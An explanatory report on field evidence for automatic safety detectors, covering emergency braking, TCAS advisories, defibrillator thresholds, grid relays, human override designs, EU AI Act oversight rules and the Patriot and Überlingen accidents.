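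The Japanese registry study *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients* describes earlier devices that treated heart rates of 150–170 beats per minute and above. After MADIT-RIT, the recommended settings started treatment at 200–250, with a 60 s delay or monitoring alone for rates from 170. In 2015, four heart-rhythm societies jointly advised treating such patients only above 185–200 beats per minute, and only after the rhythm had lasted 6 to 12 s or 30 beats. Many people still had devices with the old settings, so clinics had to reprogram them.

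Some doctors use a higher threshold, setting defibrillators to treat only heart rates above 220 beats per minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients with this setting. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy, and the doctors attributed no deaths to the setting. The registry had no comparison group, so it can't show that a threshold of 220 is better than 200.

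### Crash records of automatic braking

Researchers have measured the effect of automatic braking on crashes by comparing cars with and without it. The insurers' institute IIHS could do this fairly well while the equipment was still optional. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle-year for versions of the same models with and without the equipment. Cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the car ahead 50% less often, and those with only a warning did so 27% less often.

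The largest study comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA that the research organisation MITRE runs. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* matched manufacturers' equipment records with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Automatic braking reduced crashes into the car ahead by 46% for 2015–2017 models and, according to CollisionWeek's *Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), by 52% for the newest ones.

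Confounding is a much bigger concern than chance in samples this large. It occurs when equipped and unequipped cars differ in other ways that affect crashes. People who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully, and equipped cars tend to be newer and often have better headlights or tyres. Comparing cars of the same model with and without the equipment removes many differences between vehicles, but not those between drivers.

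The improvement by model year, from 46% to 52%, is harder to interpret. By 2023, nearly all new cars had automatic braking, so there were few unequipped cars of the same age for comparison. Some of the rise could therefore reflect a change in the comparison cars. Better sensors and software are a plausible explanation for the rest. In the 2023 track tests, good systems could stop from much higher speeds than earlier tests required.

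Crash studies often adjust for differences in mileage and driving habits by using a second type of crash for comparison. A common choice is being struck from behind, which automatic braking is assumed not to affect. But Cicchino found that cars with both a warning and automatic braking were struck from behind 20% more often. Suppose unequipped cars hit the car ahead 1,000 times and are struck from behind 1,000 times, while the same number of equipped cars hit the car ahead 500 times and are struck from behind 1,200 times. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.42, so the estimated reduction is 58% when the true figure is 50%. The extra rear strikes, a harm of sudden braking, make the system look more effective than it is. An assessor should therefore check which crashes a study used for comparison.

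The results for pedestrians are much weaker. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* gives a 9% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside cars, the first statistically significant effect PARTS had found for pedestrian braking. That group includes cyclists and people using scooters or wheelchairs, who may be harder for some systems to recognise. In a 2022 study, IIHS found a reduction of about 27% for pedestrians alone. It found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Since most pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, the effect on deaths could be smaller than the effect on crashes.

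A later study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), looked only at crashes with injuries. MITRE reports significant reductions in these crashes with both ordinary and pedestrian automatic braking, and again larger reductions in newer models. The benefit is therefore not limited to harmless bumps, which might have accounted for much of the earlier results.

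### Complaints about phantom braking

Crash studies measure the net effect on the crashes they count, but provide little information about how often a car brakes when there is no hazard. NHTSA has relied mainly on complaints to assess this. The table shows its investigations of Tesla and Honda cars, along with the crashes alleged in all the reports the agency reviewed.

| Cars | Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Per 100,000 vehicles | Alleged crashes | Outcome |
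|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, 2021–2022 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 170 | 0 | Closed without action, June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, 2017–2022 | Almost 3 million | 1,294 | 43 | 47 | Upgraded to an engineering analysis, 2024 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 295,000 | 106 | 36 | 3 | Pending with no recall, December 2025 |

The Tesla inquiry concerned cruise control and the driver-assistance systems Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, not emergency braking. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), drivers typically reported losing 10–20 mph within 1 to 3 s at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Losing 20 mph in 2 s is an average deceleration of 0.46 g, almost twice the limit in the American track test for false braking. Drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator.

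Some of the reports were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and camera data to cameras alone. The company released software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated hazard, but said that closing it did not rule out a safety defect.

The Honda investigations concern automatic emergency braking. The first began with 278 complaints about 1.7 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022). Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reports that NHTSA had 1,294 complaints when it widened the investigation, including 31 alleging a crash and 50 alleging an injury. With other sources included, NHTSA counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents. The other, smaller investigation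 covers 295,125 vehicles, according to FOX 5 DC's *US probing 295K Honda vehicles over inadvertent automatic emergency braking* (2025).

The Teslas drew four times as many complaints per car as the CR-V and Accord, but no alleged crashes. These rates can't establish how often the cars braked falsely relative to each other, because nobody knows what share of false braking leads to a complaint. Tesla had received 25,731 reports. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted 25,900 in all, or 22 for each complaint to the agency. For the Insight and Passport, it counted 475 reports, or 4.5 for each complaint.

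The number of complaints also depends on publicity. NHTSA observed that complaints about Teslas coincided with a recall, the opening of its own investigation and media coverage. Drivers can also be wrong, since a car may brake for a real hazard they didn't see. Calculating a rate requires the distance driven, which the agency's summaries don't give. If each Tesla covered 15,000 km a year for four years, the fleet drove about 42 billion km. The complaints to NHTSA would then imply one false braking per 35 million km, and the larger count would imply one per 1.6 million km. The true rate could be many times higher than either.

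Complaints are better at revealing that a fault exists and what conditions trigger it. The Tesla reports also give a rough upper limit on the crash risk per event. None of the 25,900 reports described a crash. If drivers who crashed were at least as likely to report the event as those who didn't, the risk was below about one crash in 8,600 events, with 95% confidence. Unlike external defibrillators, most cars keep no record that reviewers could use to calculate a field error rate.

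### What pilots do with collision-avoidance advisories

Collision avoidance works only if the pilot follows the system's order, called a resolution advisory (RA). The aircraft's transponder sends each RA to radar on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used these messages to measure how often pilots complied, over 12 months and more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace.

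Advisories are rare, at one per 6,567 flight hours according to Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) in *What's Going On Up There?*. They classified pilots' responses by the aircraft's vertical speed 8 s after the advisory, and again at 12 s if the advisory lasted long enough.

| Response | After 8 s | After 12 s |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
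| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The figures at 8 s are too harsh on pilots. International standards assume that a pilot starts to respond within 5 s and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, which changes the vertical speed by about 480 feet per minute every second. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when the system orders a climb at the same rate. A pilot who responds as the standards assume is still descending slightly at 8 s and reaches the required climb rate after about 11 s.

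Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement. With it, they found far fewer opposite responses, around 5% for climb and descend advisories. Airbus reports EUROCONTROL figures in which 29.8% of responses fell short of the target and 11.5% were absent, excessive or opposite, leaving about 59% correct. For climb and descend advisories, only about a third were correct. The broad conclusion holds under both methods, but the figure of 34% in the wrong direction probably doesn't. Because radar updates every 4 s, recordings from the aircraft would be better evidence.

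EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA also surveyed 3,800 pilots. The pilots reported that they did not follow 15% of advisories and did the opposite of what 6% instructed. The most common reason, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because compliance in the radar data was also poor at high altitude, where aircraft are harder to see in time.

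Many advisories may look unnecessary from the cockpit. About 65% told the pilot to level off, which the system typically does when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned level. An aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, 1,500 feet below another, will reach the other's height in 30 s if it keeps climbing. The pilot may already intend to stop 1,000 feet below, but the system bases its prediction on the aircraft's current movement. These advisories can occur even when air traffic control has separated the aircraft correctly, so many are nuisance alarms. The study didn't classify each advisory, so 65% is not a measured nuisance rate.

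Even so, a pilot can't safely ignore these advisories, because some aircraft fail to level off. Following an advisory left the aircraft farther apart vertically, though Michalski and Drozdowski found too few close cases to estimate the effect on collisions. More worryingly, when an advisory isn't working, the system issues another to strengthen or reverse it, and pilots failed to respond correctly to over half of these.

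The radar records also show how often the system was unavailable or restricted, which no test of the detector would reveal. Of 122,068 airline flights over 14 days, 1.4% flew with the system out of service, switched off or missing, and another 0.6% had it in a mode that gives only a preliminary alert. About one flight in 50 therefore could not receive advisories for at least part of the time.

### Misoperations on the power grid

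Protection relays have better field statistics than cars, because grid companies in North America report both correct and incorrect operations. A misoperation is an unnecessary trip, a failure to trip or a trip that comes too late. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) calculates a yearly misoperation rate for each region by dividing misoperations by all protection-system operations.

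WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the western region in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. The statistical margin for a single quarter is about one percentage point either way, so small changes between quarters mean little. In the central region, the rate for 2024 was nearly 6%, the lowest in six years, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

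Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* finds that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of misoperation. This is expected when real faults are rare. Designers also often install two relays, either of which can open the breaker, and this adds false trips.

The 4.3% rate most closely resembles the share of a detector's alarms that are wrong. It is not a false-alarm rate per hour or the chance of missing a fault, because a relay that correctly never trips in a year adds nothing to the denominator. To learn how often relays miss faults, an assessor would have to divide failures to trip by the number of faults.

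A false trip can still make a small disturbance worse. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* reports that 34 of the 60 transmission events NERC recorded in 2024 involved misoperations, down from 46 of 70 the year before. But the grid has spare lines, and the American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC judged the grid to have performed reliably in 2025. A 5% share of wrong actions is tolerable on the grid partly because a false trip usually does little harm.

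### Why randomised trials are so rare

Of all these designs, only a randomised trial can establish that a setting causes fewer deaths without having to assume that the groups were alike. It also takes time and enough events. For two equal groups, a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a true hazard ratio h, the total number of events needed is about

31 / (ln h)²

| Effect to detect | Hazard ratio | Events needed |
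|---|---|---|
| 50% fewer rear-end crashes | 0.5 | 65 |
| 20% fewer deaths | 0.8 | 620 |
| 9% fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists | 0.91 | 3,500 |

The conventional and high-rate groups in MADIT-RIT together had 50 deaths, enough to detect only a very large effect. If about 5% of patients die in 1.4 years, a trial would need about 13,000 patients to detect a 20% reduction in deaths. A trial of pedestrian braking would need about 15 million car-years if one car in 4,000 hits a pedestrian or cyclist each year.

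The practical and ethical obstacles to randomised trials of car safety systems are greater than the problem of sample size. If one car in 150 runs into the car ahead each year, a trial of about 13,000 cars could detect a halving of such crashes within a year. But few manufacturers would switch off a safety system they had already sold, and the people in the car behind can't give consent. Regulators don't ask for such trials before approval, and once most people believe that a system saves lives, withholding it is hard to justify. MADIT-RIT avoided much of this difficulty by comparing settings that doctors could already choose, in consenting patients whom hospitals were following anyway.

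Field records provide some of the missing evidence, but some take longer to produce it than others. Grid companies can calculate a misoperation rate every quarter, and a year of radar data was enough to measure pilots' compliance. Crash studies aren't possible until enough equipped cars are on the road, and the Tesla investigation lasted more than four years and ended without producing a false-braking rate.

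Manufacturers that update cars remotely could run trials much more cheaply. Tesla, for example, could have sent its 2022 updates to a random half of the cars a month before the rest. Owners in both halves would have seen the same publicity, and if they did not know which software they had, they should have reported a similar share of false braking. The ratio of complaints between the two groups would then have shown how well the updates worked, even though complaint counts do not give the true rate of false braking. Such a trial takes away nothing that drivers already have. It could also compare operating thresholds if the manufacturer recorded missed detections as well as false braking.

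## Human override in seconds: designs and experiments

Drivers whose Teslas braked for no reason usually cancelled the braking with the accelerator, and airline pilots often did not follow their collision-avoidance system's instructions. Whether such overrides make people safer depends on how much time the driver or pilot has and how good their judgement is when they override the system.

### Where the person comes in

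| Design | Example | Time it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A defibrillator that shocks only when the rescuer presses a button | The person's full response time, before the action starts | Silence means no action, so a slow answer becomes a missed detection |
| Veto during a countdown | A braking system that announces itself and waits | A countdown as long as the person's response time | The countdown is too short to use, or it makes the action late |
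| Strong control input | Flooring the accelerator during automatic braking | None beforehand, but a wrong action continues until the person reacts | The input comes too late, or a panicking driver presses the wrong pedal |
| Off switch | Turning off automatic braking before driving on a racetrack | None in the emergency, because the person acts beforehand | The detector is still off when a real danger arrives |
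| No override | A driverless car without pedals | None | Nobody on board can correct a wrong action |
| Machine overrides person | A fighter jet that pulls up by itself | None | A person who is right has to fight the machine |

Human approval works for many external defibrillators because the time available to act is measured in minutes. If each minute of delay reduces the chance of survival by 10–12%, taking three seconds to press the button lowers it by about half a percent. Pressing the button also gives the rescuer a chance to check that nobody is touching the patient. But most rescuers can't read a heart rhythm, so their approval is hardly a second opinion on it.

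A strong control input suits a car better because it lets the brakes act at once. But if the alarm is false, the driver can only cut the braking short, not prevent it. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² without warning and the driver takes 1.5 s to respond, the car slows by 43 km/h before the driver intervenes.

Some future cars may have no override. Vimal (2026) reports in *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* that in June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for hand- and foot-operated brakes in vehicles built only for driverless operation. NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days to comment. The manufacturer of such a vehicle can't count a passenger's braking as a safeguard against wrong decisions, so it needs stronger evidence for the detector itself.

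### When a veto lowers safety

If the person has to answer before the machine acts, an override can help only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget − time the machine needs

For the braking car at 60 km/h with a sensor range of 25 m, the right-hand side is 0.16 s, and no driver can respond that quickly. When there is enough time, the person must also be right more often than the detector in cases where they disagree. If misses and false alarms cause different amounts of harm, each disagreement must be weighted by the harm at stake.

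Suppose a detector raises 1,000 alarms, of which 900 are true, and a person who can override it judges each situation correctly 90% of the time, whether or not the danger is real. The person rejects 90 of the 100 false alarms but also 90 of the 900 true ones, so half of their 180 overrides are wrong. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, these overrides make the system much more dangerous.

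The next table also assumes that half of the person's answers come too late. It counts a false alarm as one unit of harm and a miss as ten.

| Design | False alarms acted on | True alarms not acted on | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Veto | 55 | 45 | 505 |
| Approval before action | 5 | 495 | 4,955 |

Requiring a person's approval does so badly because every true alarm they answer late is missed. With a veto, the machine's decision stands if the person answers late. Even so, the veto lowers total harm only if the person rejects fewer than 1% of true alarms while still rejecting 90% of false ones.

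The result reverses when most alarms are false. If only 10 of the 1,000 alarms are true and the person always answers in time, the veto cuts the harm from 990 units to 109. But a detector that never acted would cause only 100 units of harm, by missing the 10 real dangers. A veto that helps this much is a sign that the operating threshold is too low, and an assessor should ask the manufacturer to raise it before giving credit for the human veto.

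The example also assumes that the person and the detector make independent mistakes. Fog or glare can mislead both a driver and a camera, in which case the driver will reject fewer of the false alarms.

### The pilot inside the calculation

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, relies on a standard pilot response, which for a first advisory is a 5 s delay followed by a 0.25 g acceleration. If the advisory then changes, SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025) allows only 2.5 s, and the assumed acceleration rises to 0.35 g if the new advisory reverses the direction or demands a faster climb or descent.

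These numbers affect which advisory the pilot hears. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), TCAS first projects a climb and a descent, each starting after 5 s, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical separation. It then projects the advisories in that direction and selects the weakest one that achieves the required separation. This spares pilots violent manoeuvres, but a pilot who responds slowly may be following an advisory too weak for the time left.

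*Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) simulates unmanned aircraft with three fixed delays: 1 s for an automatic response, 4 s for a quick remote pilot, and 12 s for one who may first talk to an air traffic controller. Suppose a level aircraft is ordered, 25 s before the closest approach, to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If it accelerates at 0.25 g, it gains about 560 feet by the closest approach with a 1 s delay, 490 feet with 4 s, and 290 feet with 12 s. With the standard 5 s delay, it gains about 460 feet, and each additional second reduces the climb by 25 feet.

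The same simulation study also uses a random delay with a mean of 4 s and a standard deviation of 2.5 s, drawn from a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. A quarter of the responses would take longer than 5 s. A designer would have to allow 8.7 s to include 95% of responses and 12.9 s to include 99%. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) reports that the apparent safety of ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft, depends critically in simulation on how the evaluators model the remote pilot.

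Smith et al. (2023) put helicopter pilots in a simulator with ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version of ACAS X, which can order turns as well as climbs and descents. With varying levels of automation, the pilots complied with every advisory within 5 s, and no aircraft came dangerously close to another. Trained people can therefore meet the assumption when they expect advisories and have agreed to take part in a study of them. The result is weak evidence of how a crew that gets one advisory in several thousand flight hours would respond, and pilots did much worse in the European radar records.

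An assessor should therefore require evidence from service for the 5 s figure. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX also depended on an assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, in that case to a fault in the automation.

### How long drivers take to resume control

Most research on drivers' response times concerns cars that steer themselves until they alert the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in 2019. The average time to take over was about 2.7 s, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 s to almost 20 s. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations and later when they were holding a phone or looking at something else. Response times also varied more in conditions with slower averages, so some drivers in those conditions were very slow to respond.

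In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton told 26 drivers there was no hurry to resume control, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to do so. The longest times would be misleading for an emergency, since a driver who sees a stopped lorry ahead won't wait 25 s. But they are relevant to a designer who wants to use a calm request as the first stage of a longer warning.

In 2013, Gold and colleagues compared drivers who had 5 s before reaching an obstacle with drivers who had 7 s. The drivers with 5 s reacted sooner but made worse decisions. In the model above, a shorter countdown can therefore increase the share of answers that arrive quickly but reduce the share that are right. This would look like an improvement in a test that measures only how soon the driver touches the brake or steering wheel.

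Emergency braking differs from these experiments because the driver is already steering and should be watching the road. That removes the time needed to put down a phone and find the pedals, though many drivers in rear-end crashes are distracted too. A manufacturer that wants credit for an override should measure responses to unexpected braking in its own car and report the slowest responses as well as the mean.

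### False alarms, compliance and reliance

Whether people override a detector also depends on their experience with it. Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm when it sounds) from reliance (carrying on without checking while it is silent). One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed detections to reduce reliance.

In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how misses and false alarms affect people's use of an imperfect alarm. In their experiment, 32 students tracked a target while the alarm helped them monitor a system. As expected, misses seemed to affect only reliance, meaning how far the students trusted the alarm when it was silent. False alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, meaning how readily the students responded when it sounded, and hurt overall performance more than misses did. A plausible reason is that people who stop believing the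 alarm keep checking the underlying data, which takes attention away from the main task.

When a car brakes automatically, the driver complies by staying off the accelerator. Repeated false braking teaches drivers to override it by pressing the accelerator, and they may do the same when the danger is real. Very few false alarms can instead lead drivers to rely on the system too much. Drivers who have never seen it fail may follow more closely or look away for longer, so better specificity doesn't guarantee that they will catch the remaining errors.

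In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect alarms and diagnostic aids and estimated that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70%. This figure would make a poor acceptance threshold for the detectors discussed here, although designers often quote it. Reliability in this sense is the share of all the aid's judgements that are correct. In a laboratory task where half the trials are dangerous, if an aid is right 70% of the time in both kinds of trial, 70% of its alarms are true. When danger is rare, a detector can be right in 99.99% of its decisions even though only 1% of its alarms are true. People would learn to ignore such a detector, even though it would easily pass the 70% threshold.

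The studies also concern people who use an aid while doing the task themselves, so they show when advice is worth having but can't establish when a machine should brake without human approval.

Frequent false alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 conflict alerts from American air traffic control centres in 2009. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore the true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, and often deal with a conflict before the alert sounds. The finding is encouraging for the use of detectors where people have a good independent view of the danger and time to look at it.

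Showing people why an alarm has sounded can also help. *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. The pilots agreed with the alerts significantly more often when the display was consistent with the alerts' logic. A pilot who judges danger by distance, for example, may see no reason to obey an alert based on where the other aircraft is heading. A better display could resolve many such disagreements, but only when the pilot has time to read it.

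### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16s takes control from the pilot to stop the aircraft flying into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, writes that such crashes, in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into terrain, account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots can faint under high acceleration, become disoriented or fixate on a target. The system exists for these cases, in which asking the pilot for approval would be useless.

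The software continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It starts the recovery only when waiting longer would leave too little height. Air Combat Command separately lists the requirement that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot but has an override.

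A simple calculation shows why it matters that an automatic pull-up starts at the last moment. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30° and 250 m/s, so it loses 125 m of height every second. A 5 g pull-up takes about 210 m of height, ignoring the time needed to roll upright and build up acceleration. A two-second countdown before the pull-up would raise the trigger height to about 460 m. Fighter pilots often dive to such heights on purpose, so many of the added warnings would be nuisance alarms.

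The designers count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts before a pilot who was aware of the ground would have pulled up. This is a much better criterion than the raw number of activations, because it takes into account whose task the system interrupted and when. Developers can measure when pilots would pull up by having test pilots dive at terrain and recording how late they are willing to recover. The result depends on which pilots they choose, since a cautious pilot would leave a larger margin than one trained to attack at low level.

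Acting late leaves little room for errors in the map or the aircraft's measured position. A safety buffer helps, but enlarging it causes earlier recoveries and more nuisance activations. Carmakers face the same trade-off when they decide how long to give a driver to swerve, although a fighter pulling up usually has no one close behind it.

The count of lives saved has grown over the years:

- The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.
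- A later count, in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

One of these pilots was a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness under high acceleration. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the pilot's later meeting with the squadron that had tested the system.

The defibrillator trials showed that a correct activation doesn't prove someone would otherwise have died. The case that an activation saved a life is stronger here because the system activates so late. In the example dive, a pilot pulling 9 g, about the most an F-16 allows, could still recover if they started 0.8 s after the automatic system would have. Few pilots who hadn't noticed the ground until then would manage it, and an unconscious pilot couldn't.

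The number of saves doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to act. The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these ground collisions, which would eliminate almost three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. To check that figure against service records, an assessor would need the number of ground collisions among equipped aircraft as well as the number of saves. The system moved to the F-35 in 2019, and Weber describes a further version that also avoids collisions with other aircraft. Those collisions are harder to prevent with a rule that waits until the last moment to act, because the other aircraft can turn.

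### Who may switch off a car's brakes

A driver can cancel a single automatic braking event by pressing the accelerator, while an off switch disables the system until someone turns it back on. UN Regulation 152 permits such a switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions by the driver and the system comes back on at the next start. In FMVSS 127, NHTSA bans any control whose only function is to turn automatic braking off.

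The ban still allows the braking to be disabled in several cases. Selecting a towing mode may disable it, since hard braking can make a car jackknife if its trailer has no brakes. NHTSA expects the car to detect an attached trailer or snowplough and disable the braking automatically. The car may also disable it after detecting a sensor fault. The malfunction light must then come on, and the braking must return at the next start unless the driver had selected low-range four-wheel drive for slow off-road driving.

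Police vehicles are the one exception to the ban. Officers sometimes drive into a suspect's car on purpose to stop it, or drive in tight formation in a convoy, and automatic braking could interfere with both. Manufacturers may therefore fit an off switch to vehicles that a police agency owns. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic emergency braking* also lets workshops add a way to turn the braking off temporarily, but this permission doesn't apply to any other safety standard. NHTSA expects sellers to disable the switch before selling a police car to a private owner. It refused a similar exception for ambulances and fire engines, on the grounds that their owners can already modify them.

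Carmakers asked for a switch that would let any driver turn off automatic braking. They gave examples of when it might be needed: on racetracks, in parades, in support cars at cycling races, and when a kayak on the roof hangs over the windscreen and confuses the sensors. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also warned that drivers might turn off electronic stability control just to disable automatic braking, and so lose both protections. NHTSA replied that manufacturers decide whether turning off one also turns off the other, and that false braking is an engineering problem that a switch wouldn't solve.

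After the rule came out, Volkswagen supplied data on 12 million trips by more than 30,000 European cars with an off switch for the braking. Drivers had used the switch on fewer than 0.005% of the trips, or about 600. Only 0.2% of the cars, around 60, had the braking turned off more than ten times, but those cars could account for most of the 600 trips. NHTSA rejected the comparison in November 2024 because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States.

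That was a weak reply to useful data. If American drivers used a switch as rarely as European drivers do, and those trips were no riskier than others, about 0.02 fewer lives would be saved each year, out of the 362 that NHTSA expects the standard to save. The trips would have to be some 55 times as dangerous as average to cause one more death a year. A better argument for the ban is that the carmakers themselves predict more false braking under the American standard. That would give drivers more reason to turn the system off, so the carmakers can't easily assume that Americans would use the switch as rarely as Europeans do.

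NHTSA's summary of its November 2026 proposal mentions no change to the ban. But its request for data on unexpected braking would be a good opportunity to also collect data on how often drivers turn a system off, which is an easy way to measure how many nuisance alarms they get.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law approaches the question from the side of the person. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

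- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

As adopted in 2024, the Act doesn't apply this article directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval laws, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Medical devices came under the Act directly, so the article matters for a defibrillator whose learned component makes it a high-risk system.

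The words "appropriate and proportionate" in Article 14 can sensibly be read to let a doctor oversee an implanted defibrillator over weeks instead of seconds, by setting the operating threshold, reviewing the stored heart recordings and suspending treatment in a clinic if necessary. Requiring a human veto over every action would be dangerous, because the patient may be unconscious and halting the device during ventricular fibrillation is unsafe.

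The wording would also let a manufacturer add a stop button that hardly anyone could press within the time budget and present it as human oversight. An assessor can check for this by asking how many representative users, given no advance notice, stopped a wrong action in time and how many stopped a correct one.

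## Accident investigations

Investigators can often reconstruct to the second what a detector did before an accident and how long people had to correct it. In each of the five cases below, they also found that designers, regulators or commanders had relied on a wrong assumption.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, its software classifies them, and the system can launch interceptors automatically or when an operator approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

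Early on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment for answering had probably failed without warning its crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query, and its communications equipment was still in transit, so its operators couldn't easily ask anyone else about the aircraft.

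The operators had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they believed a missile was coming for them, and they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

On 2 April, another Patriot unit mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down. Operators facing a ballistic missile have only seconds to decide.

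The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system's largely automatic procedure suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. It shot down two of those aircraft, about one per 20,000 sorties, a rate that a normal test programme would be unlikely to reveal.

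The safety argument also relied on the identity query and the operator to catch the software's mistakes. But the query often didn't work, and the operators saw little beyond what the software showed them. The board sensibly recommended giving operators more control, but this would have done little to protect the Tornado unless the operators also had a second source of information.

### Überlingen, 2002

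On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided at night over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the same Swiss controller, and both had TCAS. The timeline comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
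|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; the crew starts to descend | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the crew obeys about 2 s later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "Increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about the TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | |

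A fifth crew member in the Tupolev's cockpit, a pilot with no official role on the flight, pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then said the other aircraft was on their right, but it was on their left.

TCAS had ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, which works only if neither crew does the opposite. Even if the Tupolev had stayed level, the two aircraft would have passed about 700 feet apart had the Boeing kept to its initial descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The controller didn't know about either order until the Boeing's crew mentioned theirs, 23 seconds after they received it.

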